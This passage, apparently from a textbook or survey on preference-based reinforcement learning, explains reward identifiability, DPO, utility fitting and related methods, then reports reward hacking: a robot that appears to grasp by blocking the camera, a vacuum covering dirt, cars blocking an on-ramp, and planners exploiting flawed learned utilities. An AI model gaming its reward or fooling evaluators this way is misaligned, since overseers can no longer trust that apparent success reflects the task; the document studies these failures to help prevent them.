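Comparisons never determine a reward function completely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a test for when this matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

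f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In words, any two rewards that produce the same answers must also lead to the same policy.

Some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which only changes the unit. Another is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, if γ = 1 and Φ is minus the number of steps left to the kitchen, the robot gains 1 for every step closer and loses 1 for every step back. Each step back cancels a step closer, so shaping adds the same total to every complete trip from the same starting point.

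Adding a constant to the reward at every step is more dangerous. If the expert compares only clips of equal length, a learner that assumes partial return cannot distinguish a reward of −1 per step from one of +1, because the extra 2 points per step add the same total to both clips. But complete trips differ in length. With the added constant, route B rises from −12 to 12 and route C from −20 to 20, so the robot now prefers the longer route. It can earn even more by wandering forever and never delivering the water. Knox and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the partial-return model did "catastrophically poorly" without a correction on tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

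One solution is to make every trajectory the same length, so that a robot that arrives early keeps collecting rewards in the kitchen until time runs out. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness partly explains why researchers so often use tasks of fixed length. Another solution is to compare complete trips of different lengths, because the constant no longer cancels. If the expert prefers B to C, a reward of +1 per step is inconsistent with her answer.

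Comparisons may also fail to reveal the discount factor γ, in which case someone has to supply it separately. If each segment is a single step, γ has no effect on the comparisons because there is no later step to discount. It can still change the best policy. With a penalty of 5, the robot should take route A if γ is 1, but route B if γ is 0.9, where the threshold falls to about 4.2.

Trajectory comparisons can distinguish rewards that give every policy the same average return, yet fail to distinguish rewards that have different best policies. In the slippery route example with p = 15, lowering the return of a dry short trip by 3 and raising that of a wet one by 7 leaves the risky policy's average unchanged, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. Skalse and colleagues describe this kind of redistribution between the possible results of an action as one that preserves its expected reward. It changes no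 policy's average here, but it moves a wet trip from below route C to above it, so the expert's answers would rule out the changed reward. Raising p from 15 to 30 changes the best policy but leaves her ranking of trips the same.

Whether the uncertainty is harmless also depends on the agent's environment. The single answer B ≻ A places p above 6. That is enough in the kitchen with three fixed routes, but not if someone blocks route B, which raises the threshold to 14. A learned reward can therefore pass the test in the environment where the expert gave her answers and fail it in another. Abel and colleagues prove the stronger result that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

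## How a policy is learned from the expert's answers

The agent must turn the expert's answers, such as B ≻ A and C ≻ A, into a rule for choosing actions. Wirth and colleagues group the methods for doing this by what the algorithm fits to the answers. Some methods fit a policy directly. Others fit a *preference model*, which predicts the expert's choice between two actions, and the agent takes the predicted choice. The largest group fits a utility function, then uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a policy from it.

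### Guessing which policy the expert has in mind

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assume that the expert has a target policy in mind, which the agent cannot see. The agent shows the expert short runs of two policies from the same state, and she picks the run she prefers. After each answer, the agent updates the probability that each candidate policy is the target.

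To do this it needs a way of measuring how far apart two trajectories are. Let D(τ, π) be the average distance between a trajectory τ and the trajectories that policy π produces. If π is the target, the chance of the answer τ₁ ≻ τ₂ is

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | π) = Φ( (D(τ₂, π) − D(τ₁, π)) / (√2 σ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and σ allows for the expert's mistakes. A policy gains credit when its own trips resemble the preferred trajectory more than the rejected one. Bayes' rule then combines all the answers in the set ζ:

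Pr(π | ζ) ∝ Pr(π) · Pr(answer 1 | π) · Pr(answer 2 | π) · …

Suppose candidate X's trips average 1 metre from route B and 5 metres from route A, while candidate Y's average 4 metres from B and 2 metres from A. With σ = 2, the answer B ≻ A has a probability of 0.92 under X and 0.24 under Y. If X and Y were equally likely before this answer, X now has a probability of 0.79. Real policies have continuous parameters, so the agent cannot list every policy. It draws a random sample in which probable policies appear more often, and finally returns the most probable one.

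Wilson and colleagues report that the method learned effectively on four benchmark problems. Its weak point is the distance measure. A dry trip and a wet trip along the same path are zero metres apart, so the agent would learn nothing from the expert's answer about them. Wilson and colleagues used straight-line distance. Wirth and colleagues object that this is hard to use when a state has many dimensions, and that designing a better measure takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

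### Ranking policies by their wins

The agent doesn't need a distance if the expert's comparisons rank the policies themselves. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) uses an *evolution strategy*, which draws a population of candidate policies, keeps the best and draws the next generation near them. This requires knowing which candidates are best but not by how much, so comparisons can replace returns.

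One policy beats another if its trajectories win more often than they lose. Policies can beat each other in a circle, as in the household with three routes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore rank each policy by the number of rivals it beats. Each of the three routes beats one rival, so they tie. In general, the top of the ranking is the *Smith set*, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside the group.

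The agent estimates which policies beat which others from a limited number of trips, using a procedure called a *race*. It samples a trajectory from each policy, updates the estimated win rates and their margins of error, and stops comparing two policies once it is confident that one of them wins more than half the time. The number of trips required grows with the inverse square of the amount by which the winner's win rate exceeds one half. Recognising a policy that wins 55 per cent of the time therefore takes about 16 times as many trips as recognising one that wins 70 per cent.

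In a test on artificial data, the race had to find the best five of ten options. It used fewer samples than an older race based on average values, and in most cases it was at least as accurate. However, the samples counted here are trajectories, not questions to the expert. The race compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from another, so ten policies with 20 trajectories each give 18,000 comparisons, which is too many for a person, though a program can make them. The answers also concern particular policies, so the next generation of policies needs new answers.

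### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also fits a policy without a separate utility function. Its derivation starts with a utility function and then eliminates it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in 2023 for language models, where the prompt replaces the starting state and two complete answers replace the trajectories.

Suppose for the moment that the agent knows the utility U(τ) of every trajectory from a given start. It also has a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is usually the policy it had before this stage of training. It wants high utility without straying too far from the reference:

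maximise Σ π(τ) U(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ))

Here π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The positive number β sets the price of separating them, and has nothing to do with the β that described a rater's consistency. If the policy may give the trajectories any probabilities it likes, the best choice is

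π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(U(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

For example, suppose the spill penalty is 15 and the reference policy takes each of the three routes a third of the time. The best policy then takes route B on 54 per cent of trips when β = 10 and on more than 99.9 per cent when β = 1.

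The next step turns the formula round and expresses the utility through the policy:

U(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in utility, and two trajectories from the same start have the same Z. The awkward term β log Z therefore cancels, which leaves

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = logistic( β log(π(τ₁)/π_ref(τ₁)) − β log(π(τ₂)/π_ref(τ₂)) )

with logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The policy now predicts the expert's answers by itself. DPO adjusts it to minimise the sum of −log Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) over all the answers, which makes preferred trajectories more probable relative to rejected ones. The change is largest where the current policy predicts the answer badly.

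The answer B ≻ A alone does not determine how often the robot should take route C, because a policy's fit to that answer depends on how often it takes B relative to A. With the same reference policy, a robot that takes A, B and C on 1, 10 and 89 per cent of its trips fits the answer exactly as well as one that takes them on 9, 90 and 1 per cent, since both take B ten times as often as A.

Chance in the environment causes a more serious problem. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, point out that DPO extends beyond single decisions only when the environment is deterministic, and that it needs complete trajectories from the same starting state. A dry trip and a wet trip along the slippery short route involve the same actions, so the two logarithms are equal and DPO predicts that the expert will choose the dry trip half the time, whatever the policy. The derivation fails at the formula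 for π*, which may require a higher probability of dry trips than is possible on the slippery floor.

### Predicting which action is better

A preference model leaves the expert's goal without a numeric scale and predicts only how she would rank the available actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues combine such a model with policy iteration. One round works as follows:

1. The agent picks a sample of states.
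2. In each state it tests every action with several roll-outs.
3. It compares the results for each pair of actions. If one is clearly better, it records a preference such as "in this state, left ≻ right".
4. For each pair of actions, it trains a classifier that predicts the better one from a description of the state.
5. The new policy collects the classifiers' votes in whatever state the agent is in, and takes the action with the highest total.

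Three actions need 3 classifiers and 17 actions need 136. A vote can be a fraction. Suppose that at the kitchen door the classifiers give B a score of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against C, and give C a score of 0.7 against A. Each loser receives the remainder of the vote:

- B: 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7
- C: 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9
- A: 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4

The robot takes B. These totals can only be used to compare actions within one state, which is enough for a policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that exact utilities are an unnecessary complication if the agent only needs the best action. They also see an advantage in learning a full ranking rather than just one best action for each state, because the agent can then tell which alternatives are worth trying.

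#### The first case study

To test this advantage, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared three versions of policy iteration using the same kind of roll-outs. The original version learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict that action. An intermediate version used the same information but split it into pairs, such as "best ≻ second" and "best ≻ third". The full preference-based version used every pair in which one action was clearly better, even if both were poor.

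The experiments used two standard control problems, the mountain car and a cart that has to keep a pole upright. A policy counted as successful if the car left the valley in fewer than 75 steps or the pole stayed up for more than 1,000. Both tasks usually have three actions, but the experiments also included versions that divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, which makes neighbouring actions harder to tell apart. Each version of a task had ten runs for each of 75 combinations of the number of states, the number of roll-outs and the level of statistical confidence.

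As the number of actions grew, the two versions that relied on a single best action succeeded less often, while the full version's best success rate stayed about the same. The full version also generally needed less simulated practice to reach a given success rate. The table shows how many of the sampled states each approach could learn from.

| Task | Actions | Usable states when one action must beat all others | Usable states when any clear pair will do |
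|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

With nine actions in the mountain car task, the original version discarded 85 per cent of the states it had explored. The intermediate version discarded no fewer, so splitting the information into pairs was not enough. The gain came from comparisons among actions that were not clearly best.

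The researchers then tried comparing two random actions in each state, which let the agent visit more states. With the same number of preferences, this worked about as well as comparing all the actions. But comparing all the actions was more efficient for the same amount of simulation, because simulating five actions can give ten preferences, while simulating two gives one.

A program, rather than an expert, supplied the preferences in the case study. It added up the numeric rewards from the roll-outs and recorded a preference when one average was significantly higher. The study shows that a learner can waste less of its data by keeping comparisons, even when numbers are available. It provides no evidence about learning from a person's answers, or about how the method compares with algorithms that learn numeric values for every action.

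### Fitting a utility function

An agent that learns utilities starts with a guess at U, checks how well it predicts the expert's answers and adjusts it. The usual measure of fit is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a strict answer, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to that answer, summed over the whole set:

Loss = − Σ log Pr(τᵢ₁ ≻ τᵢ₂)

If the expert calls two trajectories equal, the loss counts half of each possible answer. The probabilities usually come from the Bradley–Terry model.

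Suppose the water-carrying robot describes a trip by two features, steps and spills, and its utility is a weighted sum of the two. The initial weights are −0.5 for a step and −1 for a spill. Route A has the features (6, 1) and route B has (12, 0), so

U(A) = −0.5 × 6 − 1 × 1 = −4

U(B) = −0.5 × 12 − 1 × 0 = −6

The robot wrongly favours A, and gives the answer B ≻ A a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. The expert then gives exactly that answer. To reduce the loss, the learner moves the weights along the gradient of the log-likelihood, which for a weighted sum is

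(1 − Pr(B ≻ A)) × (features of B − features of A) = 0.88 × (6, −1) ≈ (5.28, −0.88)

With a step size of 0.05, the weights change by about (0.26, −0.04) and become (−0.24, −1.04). The probability of B ≻ A rises to 0.41, and the loss on this answer falls from 2.13 to 0.90. The implied penalty for a spill rises from 2 steps to about 4.4, still below the 6 that would put B ahead.

The learner changed the step weight six times as much as the spill weight only because the routes differ by six steps and one spill. The answer did not show that the step weight was wrong. The learner could have kept it at −0.5 and fitted the answer by moving the spill weight below −3. If the designer had measured length in tens of steps, the same rule would have changed the spill weight more than the step weight.

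The ambiguity can lead the robot to choose the wrong route. If the learner processes the same answer twice more, the weight for a step rises to about +0.04. The learner now predicts B ≻ A correctly, but the robot gets a small bonus for every step and so chooses route C over B. The answer B ≻ C would correct this by changing only the step weight.

Older methods use the same loop with other losses. A common one is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − d), where d is the utility of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one. An answer stops affecting the weights once d reaches 1. The method that Jain and others used for household objects adds a fixed multiple of the feature difference to the weights after every correction, even if the learner had predicted that correction well. Some methods keep a probability distribution over the weights and use the average utility. Wirth and colleagues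 describe using only the best-fitting weights as more optimistic, because it ignores uncertainty about the weights.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy using the utilities as rewards. The loss used to fit the utilities measures only how well they predict the expert's answers. Wirth and colleagues note that the relation between this loss and the policy's performance is unclear in general, because a policy also depends on how the environment behaves.

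### Which steps deserve the credit

In the example with two weights, the formula for a trip's utility was set in advance as one weight for each step plus another for each spill. A network without a preset formula can give every position on every route its own utility. It might fit B ≻ A with a large penalty at the slippery spot, a moderate penalty at each of A's six steps, or a bonus for entering B. If the totals are the same, these options fit the answer equally well, but they would lead to different behaviour if the robot later found a path that used the dry part of route A and avoided the slippery spot.

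This is the credit assignment problem, and Wirth and colleagues compare it to *delayed reward* in standard reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot takes route A, receives no reward on the way, and gets −16 when it arrives wet. It also has to find out which step caused the penalty, which it can do by averaging over many trips. If it crosses the first part of the hall on some trips and arrives dry, the estimated value of that part rises, while the estimate for the slippery spot stays low.

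The problem is harder for the preference-based agent. An answer compares two trajectories, so B may have won because of something good in B or something bad in A. The answer also contains no amount like −16 that the agent could average. The standard agent receives the −16 at the end, where it is correct, and only has to estimate the values of earlier states. A learner that fits step utilities has to estimate the rewards first, and the standard algorithm then treats those estimates as correct.

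Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility by how they handle credit assignment. A *value-based* utility scores a state by what is expected to follow from it, as the learned chess function did. The expert assigns the credit herself when she judges a state's long-term prospects, but the agent must know which states its actions lead to. Such utilities also assume that the agent will behave in a particular way later, and they are hard to transfer to another task. For example, a position just before the slippery spot is worth much less to a robot that must cross the spot than to one that can go round it.

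A *return-based* utility scores the whole trajectory rather than each step, as in the handover experiment. This avoids credit assignment, but the agent cannot use algorithms that need a reward at each step, and it usually needs a short list of features that describe an entire trajectory.

A *reward-based* utility assigns a number to each step and adds the numbers up. It suits standard algorithms, often has a simpler form than a value, and remains meaningful if the routes change. However, it requires that the expert's judgement really is such a sum and that the state contains everything she cares about. If she can see a sleeping baby that is missing from the robot's state, the learner will attribute her judgement to some feature that is in the state.

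Preference models face the same problem when the expert compares whole trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) looked for states that occurred in both trajectories and calculated the probability that the different actions taken there had caused the expert's answer. This can reduce the number of answers needed, but the calculated preferences may be wrong. In a later version, they assumed that every step contributed equally to the return, which further reduced the number of answers needed. The assumption fails on route A, where one slip does nearly all the harm.

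### Comparing the routes

The table compares the methods on the points that affect the expert and the designer most.

| What the agent fits | Can it reuse old answers? | Main source of error | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of policies | Yes | A distance that ignores what the expert cares about | A distance and a form for the policy |
| A ranking of policies | No, each new policy needs new comparisons | Too few trips per policy | A form for the policy |
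| A policy, with DPO | Yes | Chance in the environment, and behaviour missing from the answers | A reference policy |
| A preference model of actions | Only until the policy changes | Classifiers that fail in states outside the sample | A simulator and a description of states |
| A utility function | Yes, and it can score new trajectories | Wrong utilities for behaviour the expert has not compared | Features, or enough answers for a network to learn them |

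The second column matters most when a person supplies the answers. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth (2017) concludes that an agent must generalise from the answers it receives if it is to ask few questions. In the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, an answer describes what happens when the agent takes an action and then follows its present policy, so the algorithm starts every round with an empty set of answers. By contrast, an answer about two trajectories remains valid when the policy changes, and a utility function can apply it to trajectories the expert never sees.

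That ability is also the main risk of utilities, because a utility function can overrate a kind of trip that the expert has never seen. A policy ranking can be wrong about a policy she has just compared only through her mistakes or bad luck. On balance, utilities make sense when answers are hard to get and practice is easy, as long as the agent keeps asking. Ranking policies makes sense when a program gives the answers and nobody can describe good behaviour with features.

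### Training on whole segments

Two papers from 2026 question how utilities of single steps are derived from judgements of segments. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods use their utility function on inputs it was never trained to evaluate. The loss depends only on the sum of utilities over a segment, but the algorithm that improves the policy uses the utility of each step separately.

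Their method also learns a number for each step, in this case the action's advantage. It then uses only the total for a segment, A(τ), and trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the same weight:

maximise Σ exp(A(τ)/λ) · (sum of log π(a | s) over the steps of τ)

With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. The derivation of DPO uses the same exponential weighting, with a reference policy in place of the recorded segments and β in place of λ. If λ is too large, the agent imitates good and bad segments alike, and if it is too small, only a handful of segments count. Taranovic and colleagues choose λ through the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of a segment. Ten equally weighted segments have an effective sample size of 10, but if one far outweighs the rest, the size is close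 to 1. For the robot-arm tasks, they set the effective sample size to 10 per cent of the data.

The tests used ten Meta-World tasks and fixed data with either 50 or 500 comparisons. The segments came from four policies of different skill, and a program based on the best policy gave the answers. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the tasks and ten training runs.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
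|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data, without preferences | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL, which fits a policy directly | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Preference Transformer, which uses step utilities | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS with a Transformer network | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| PAWS with a simpler network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| Transformer, but weighting single steps | 44 | 63 |
| Simpler network, but weighting single steps | 40 | 67 |

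The last two rows are the most informative because they isolate the change from segments to single steps. With 500 comparisons, this change lowered success by 11 to 15 percentage points. In another test, the researchers trained the advantages on segments of 64 steps, then shortened the segments for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2 per cent at 64 steps to 75.8 at 32, 69.9 at 16 and 64.3 at 8. With only 50 comparisons, however, the method was barely ahead of the best alternative, and CPL did worse than imitation that ignored the preferences.

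Ten people also gave 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. When opening a door, the two versions of PAWS succeeded in 82 and 86 per cent of attempts, against 77 per cent for the best alternative. When pressing a button, they succeeded in 57 and 56 per cent, against 55 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

It is less certain why the method helps than that it does. Each segment came from a single policy, so its actions tended to be all good or all bad. Adding up 64 uncertain step scores then reliably identifies the more skilful policy, and giving every action the same weight does little harm. If good and bad actions alternate within a segment, the method rewards the bad ones too. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect single-step weights to work better when the quality of actions varies at random. For the robot on route A, weighting the whole segment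 would penalise five good steps along with the slip.

### Segments without a utility function

The method of Assmus and colleagues dispenses with the utility function and updates the policy directly from comparisons of segments. The two segments may start in different states, and the environment may involve chance. Several evaluators compare each pair, and the agent converts their votes into a difference in utility by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. If a share q prefers the first segment, the difference is

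D = log(q / (1 − q))

A share of 73 per cent gives a difference, D, of about 1. The agent makes the actions in that segment more probable if D is positive and less probable if it is negative. A limit on each update, taken from the standard algorithm PPO, prevents a few answers from changing the policy too much.

Assmus and colleagues assume that evaluators judge a segment by its rewards plus what they expect to happen next if the agent keeps following its current policy. Like evaluators in the regret model, these evaluators prefer a robot that walks towards the kitchen to one that walks away, but they don't have to know the best policy. Assmus and colleagues prove that segments give the correct direction for improving the current policy under these assumptions, provided the trajectories come from that policy.

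How long should a segment be? If the evaluators watch N steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where L is the length of a segment and ν is the largest error in an evaluator's guess about the future. Longer segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing, so the first term grows. In short segments the guess about the future matters more, so the second term grows. With γ = 0.9, about 66 per cent of the guessing error remains at a length of 5 and 14 per cent at a length of 20. In a test with a simulated cheetah, the best length increased with N, as the formula predicts.

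The researchers compared the method with three others that use no learned utility function, including online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new answers during training. In three simulated robot tasks, the method beat all the others on the longest episodes with at least one of the three segment lengths they tried. They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text, comparing sentences instead of complete answers. The method did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O, the most similar method. When the answers grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), the method reduced toxicity faster, while online DPO and P3O became slower.

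The evaluators in the robot experiments had unusual advantages. A program cast 50 votes on every pair. Instead of guessing about the future, it used the reward that the agent went on to collect in that trajectory, so a vote on a 20-step segment could reflect everything that happened afterwards. The comparison equalized the number of steps evaluated, but not the number of answers. For episodes of 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of whole trajectories contain as many steps as 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. At 50 votes each, those segment pairs require 112,500 answers for a single policy update, and the method needs new answers throughout training. Assmus and colleagues therefore recommend it only where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using rules or AI systems as evaluators. They also suggest a learned preference model to reduce the number of answers needed from people, though this could bring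 back some of the problems of a learned utility function.

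## Problems with numeric rewards and what preferences do about them

Wirth and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty of writing a numeric reward to four problems. Agents find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. The reward often has to guide the agent as well as define its goal. Some outcomes are so bad that no finite number seems right, and some objectives have no known weighting against each other. Comparisons ease all four problems, but each partly returns when the learner turns the comparisons into a utility function.

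### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without performing the intended task. Wirth and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt. The robot can earn this reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it, because the reward measures only a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the goal.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, work with four simulations from an earlier benchmark where this happens:

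- Self-driving cars on a highway receive a reward for high average speed. They block the on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge.
- An agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient under a reward that stresses the cost of treatment. It saves money at the expense of the patient's health.
- An agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic under a reward that omits their political cost. It keeps strict rules in place when few people are infected.
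- An agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid world. When it stands at a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, so it never waters them all.

In the first three cases, the designer left something out of the reward or gave it the wrong weight. An expert who compares a blocked on-ramp with flowing traffic will prefer the traffic, even if she never foresaw the trick. She will also prefer a vacuum cleaner that removes dirt to one she sees pushing a rug over it. But if she watches through the robot's own camera, or looks at tomatoes that only appear watered, she will be fooled too.

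This happened in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about that work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The agent did not need a plan to deceive, because movements that looked like a grasp won comparisons and training made them more frequent. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. But someone had to notice the problem first, and an expert might miss a similar one in a less familiar task.

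### Exploiting the learned utility function

Even if the expert sees everything and answers correctly, the agent may still go wrong, because the utility function is only an estimate of what she wants. An agent that scores hundreds of possible plans and picks the highest-scoring one tends to pick a plan whose score is an overestimate. Similar over-optimisation occurs with reward models for language models.

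Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated control tasks. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Instead of training a policy on the learned utilities, they used them to plan:

1. At each step, the agent starts from the actions that a policy cloned from recorded behaviour would take.
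2. It makes 256 random variations of this plan, each 20 steps long.
3. It simulates them and adds up the learned utilities of each one.
4. It averages the plans, giving a plan with total score U a weight proportional to exp(U/λ).
5. It takes the first action of the average and plans again.

A small λ means *hard search*, where the agent relies almost entirely on the highest-scoring plans, and a large λ means gentle search. The planner used the exact simulator, so no failure could come from mispredicting what the agent's actions would do. The table shows average true returns and, for the two robot-arm tasks, the share of successful runs.

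| | Running cheetah | Opening a drawer, program's answers | Opening a drawer, human answers | Sliding a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search with the true reward | 980 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Gentle search with learned utilities | 480 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Hard search with learned utilities | 262 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

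The cheetah's utilities came from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. A program that made occasional errors supplied 500 comparisons for the plate and for the first drawer column. In all four columns, hard search did better than the cloned policy with the true reward and worse with learned utilities. In another task, with a hopping robot, hard search lowered the return even with the true reward, because some falls happen too late for a 20-step plan to cover them.

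The human column is the most surprising. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without seeing the returns, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs he or she could decide. The resulting utility function predicted unseen answers with 97 per cent accuracy, the highest in the study, yet the drawer never opened under hard search. In a recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.

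The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they dropped those 55 pairs instead, hard search never opened the drawer, even though the remaining pairs were all ordered correctly. To choose among 256 variations of one plan, the agent needs to know which of two very similar attempts is slightly better, and people find these comparisons hardest.

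High accuracy on unseen answers therefore does not show that the learned utilities will work for planning. The drawer utilities learned from 500 program answers predicted 88 per cent of unseen answers, but their correlation with the true return across the planner's own candidates was only 0.07. The hopping robot's utilities looked almost useless on the recorded data, with a correlation of 0.08 for single steps, but reached 0.66 on the candidates.

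Bakshi and Bose also prove how large the damage can be. Suppose the agent divides its choice equally among the best k of N plans, and the errors in the plans' scores have a standard deviation of σ. The true gain over choosing a plan at random can then fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

σ · √(N/k − 1)

With σ = 1 and 256 plans, this is about 1.7 if the agent spreads its choice over the best 64 and about 16 if it picks the single best. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 256 is typically about 3 above the average, so the possible loss far exceeds the predicted gain. The worst case requires all the error to fall on the chosen plans, which is unlikely in any one step. But an agent that replans 150 times in an episode has many chances to choose a bad plan.

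Their safest remedy was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by true return, check how often the utility function's ranking matched, and limit the search accordingly. The arm then succeeded in every run, with returns of 840 and 852 in the two drawer columns and 959 for the plate. All three returns are still below the cloned policy's, and in the human column the rule switched the search off, so the preferences contributed nothing. The result also depended on who ranked the pairs. The drawer opened in all 10 runs with one researcher's rankings, but in only 5 of 10 with those of the researcher who had given the original drawer answers, because the check missed errors in the utility function that matched the researcher's own.

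Increasing the number of comparisons to 2,000 made hard search safe in the drawer task, but it stayed harmful in the plate task. The source of the comparisons mattered more than their number. When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer comparisons on trajectories the planner had produced, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. It reached 975, above the cloned policy's return, when the agent also lowered the scores of plans on which an ensemble of utility functions disagreed. This agrees with the earlier finding that an agent should keep asking about its own behaviour as it learns.

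In a window-opening task, hard search helped at every number of answers, so it is not always harmful. The networks were small, the human answers came from two people, and most figures are averages of 10 runs. Planning is also a different kind of search from training a policy, so the effect may not be the same size in both.

### Guidance mixed with the goal

A reward given only for reaching the goal can be hard to learn from. Suppose the water-carrying robot receives 100 for reaching the kitchen and nothing otherwise. If it starts with random movements, it may never get there, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. If the robot gets 1 for every step towards the kitchen and loses nothing for a step back, it can earn 500 in 1,000 steps by stepping back and forth, far more than the 100 for reaching the kitchen.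 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a racing agent that similarly circled through checkpoints for points and didn't finish the race.

Potential shaping removes this loophole by making steps back cancel steps forward, but the designer still has to put a number on every state. For a complicated movement this takes trial and error. OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Their formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by

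1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint movement + 0.05 × backward slide

The reward includes a term for backward slide to help the robot find the backflip, not because sliding is a goal, and the term's weight of 0.05 is a guess about how much help the robot needs. The robot trained on this reward did learn to flip, but much less elegantly than one trained on about 900 comparisons. A person made those comparisons in less than an hour, while the second robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

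An expert who compares clips shapes the reward without assigning numbers to partial progress. Early in training, when neither clip shows anything like a flip, she can prefer the one where the robot at least leans back. Later, she can prefer the one with the cleaner landing. OpenAI reports that agents sometimes did better with human feedback than with the environment's own reward, and attributes this to people shaping the reward better than its author had.

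The learner still has to combine the goal and the guidance towards it in one utility function. If the expert's early answers all favour the water-carrying robot that gets closest to the kitchen door, the fitted utilities may make every step spent at the door valuable, and the robot may accumulate utility by standing there. The expert can correct this when she compares a clip of a robot waiting at the door with one of a robot going in, so she has to keep answering after the robot starts to look competent.

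Another way to discourage waiting is to reward only the change in utility. Xu, Kamra and Liu tried this in simulated medicine in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a utility for each state and action, took the best action's utility as the value of the state, and rewarded the agent with the change in value from one state to the next. As with potential shaping, gains and losses cancel, so the agent gets no net reward for staying in a state or for leaving and returning to it. Their agents did about as well with these differences as with the utilities themselves.

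### Outcomes to avoid at any cost

The designer has to choose a finite penalty even for outcomes that seem to deserve an infinite one. Expected return is an average, so any chance of an infinite penalty, however small, makes it minus infinity. If death had an infinite penalty, a treatment that kills 1 patient in 100 would score the same as one that kills 50, and the agent could not learn to prefer the safer one.

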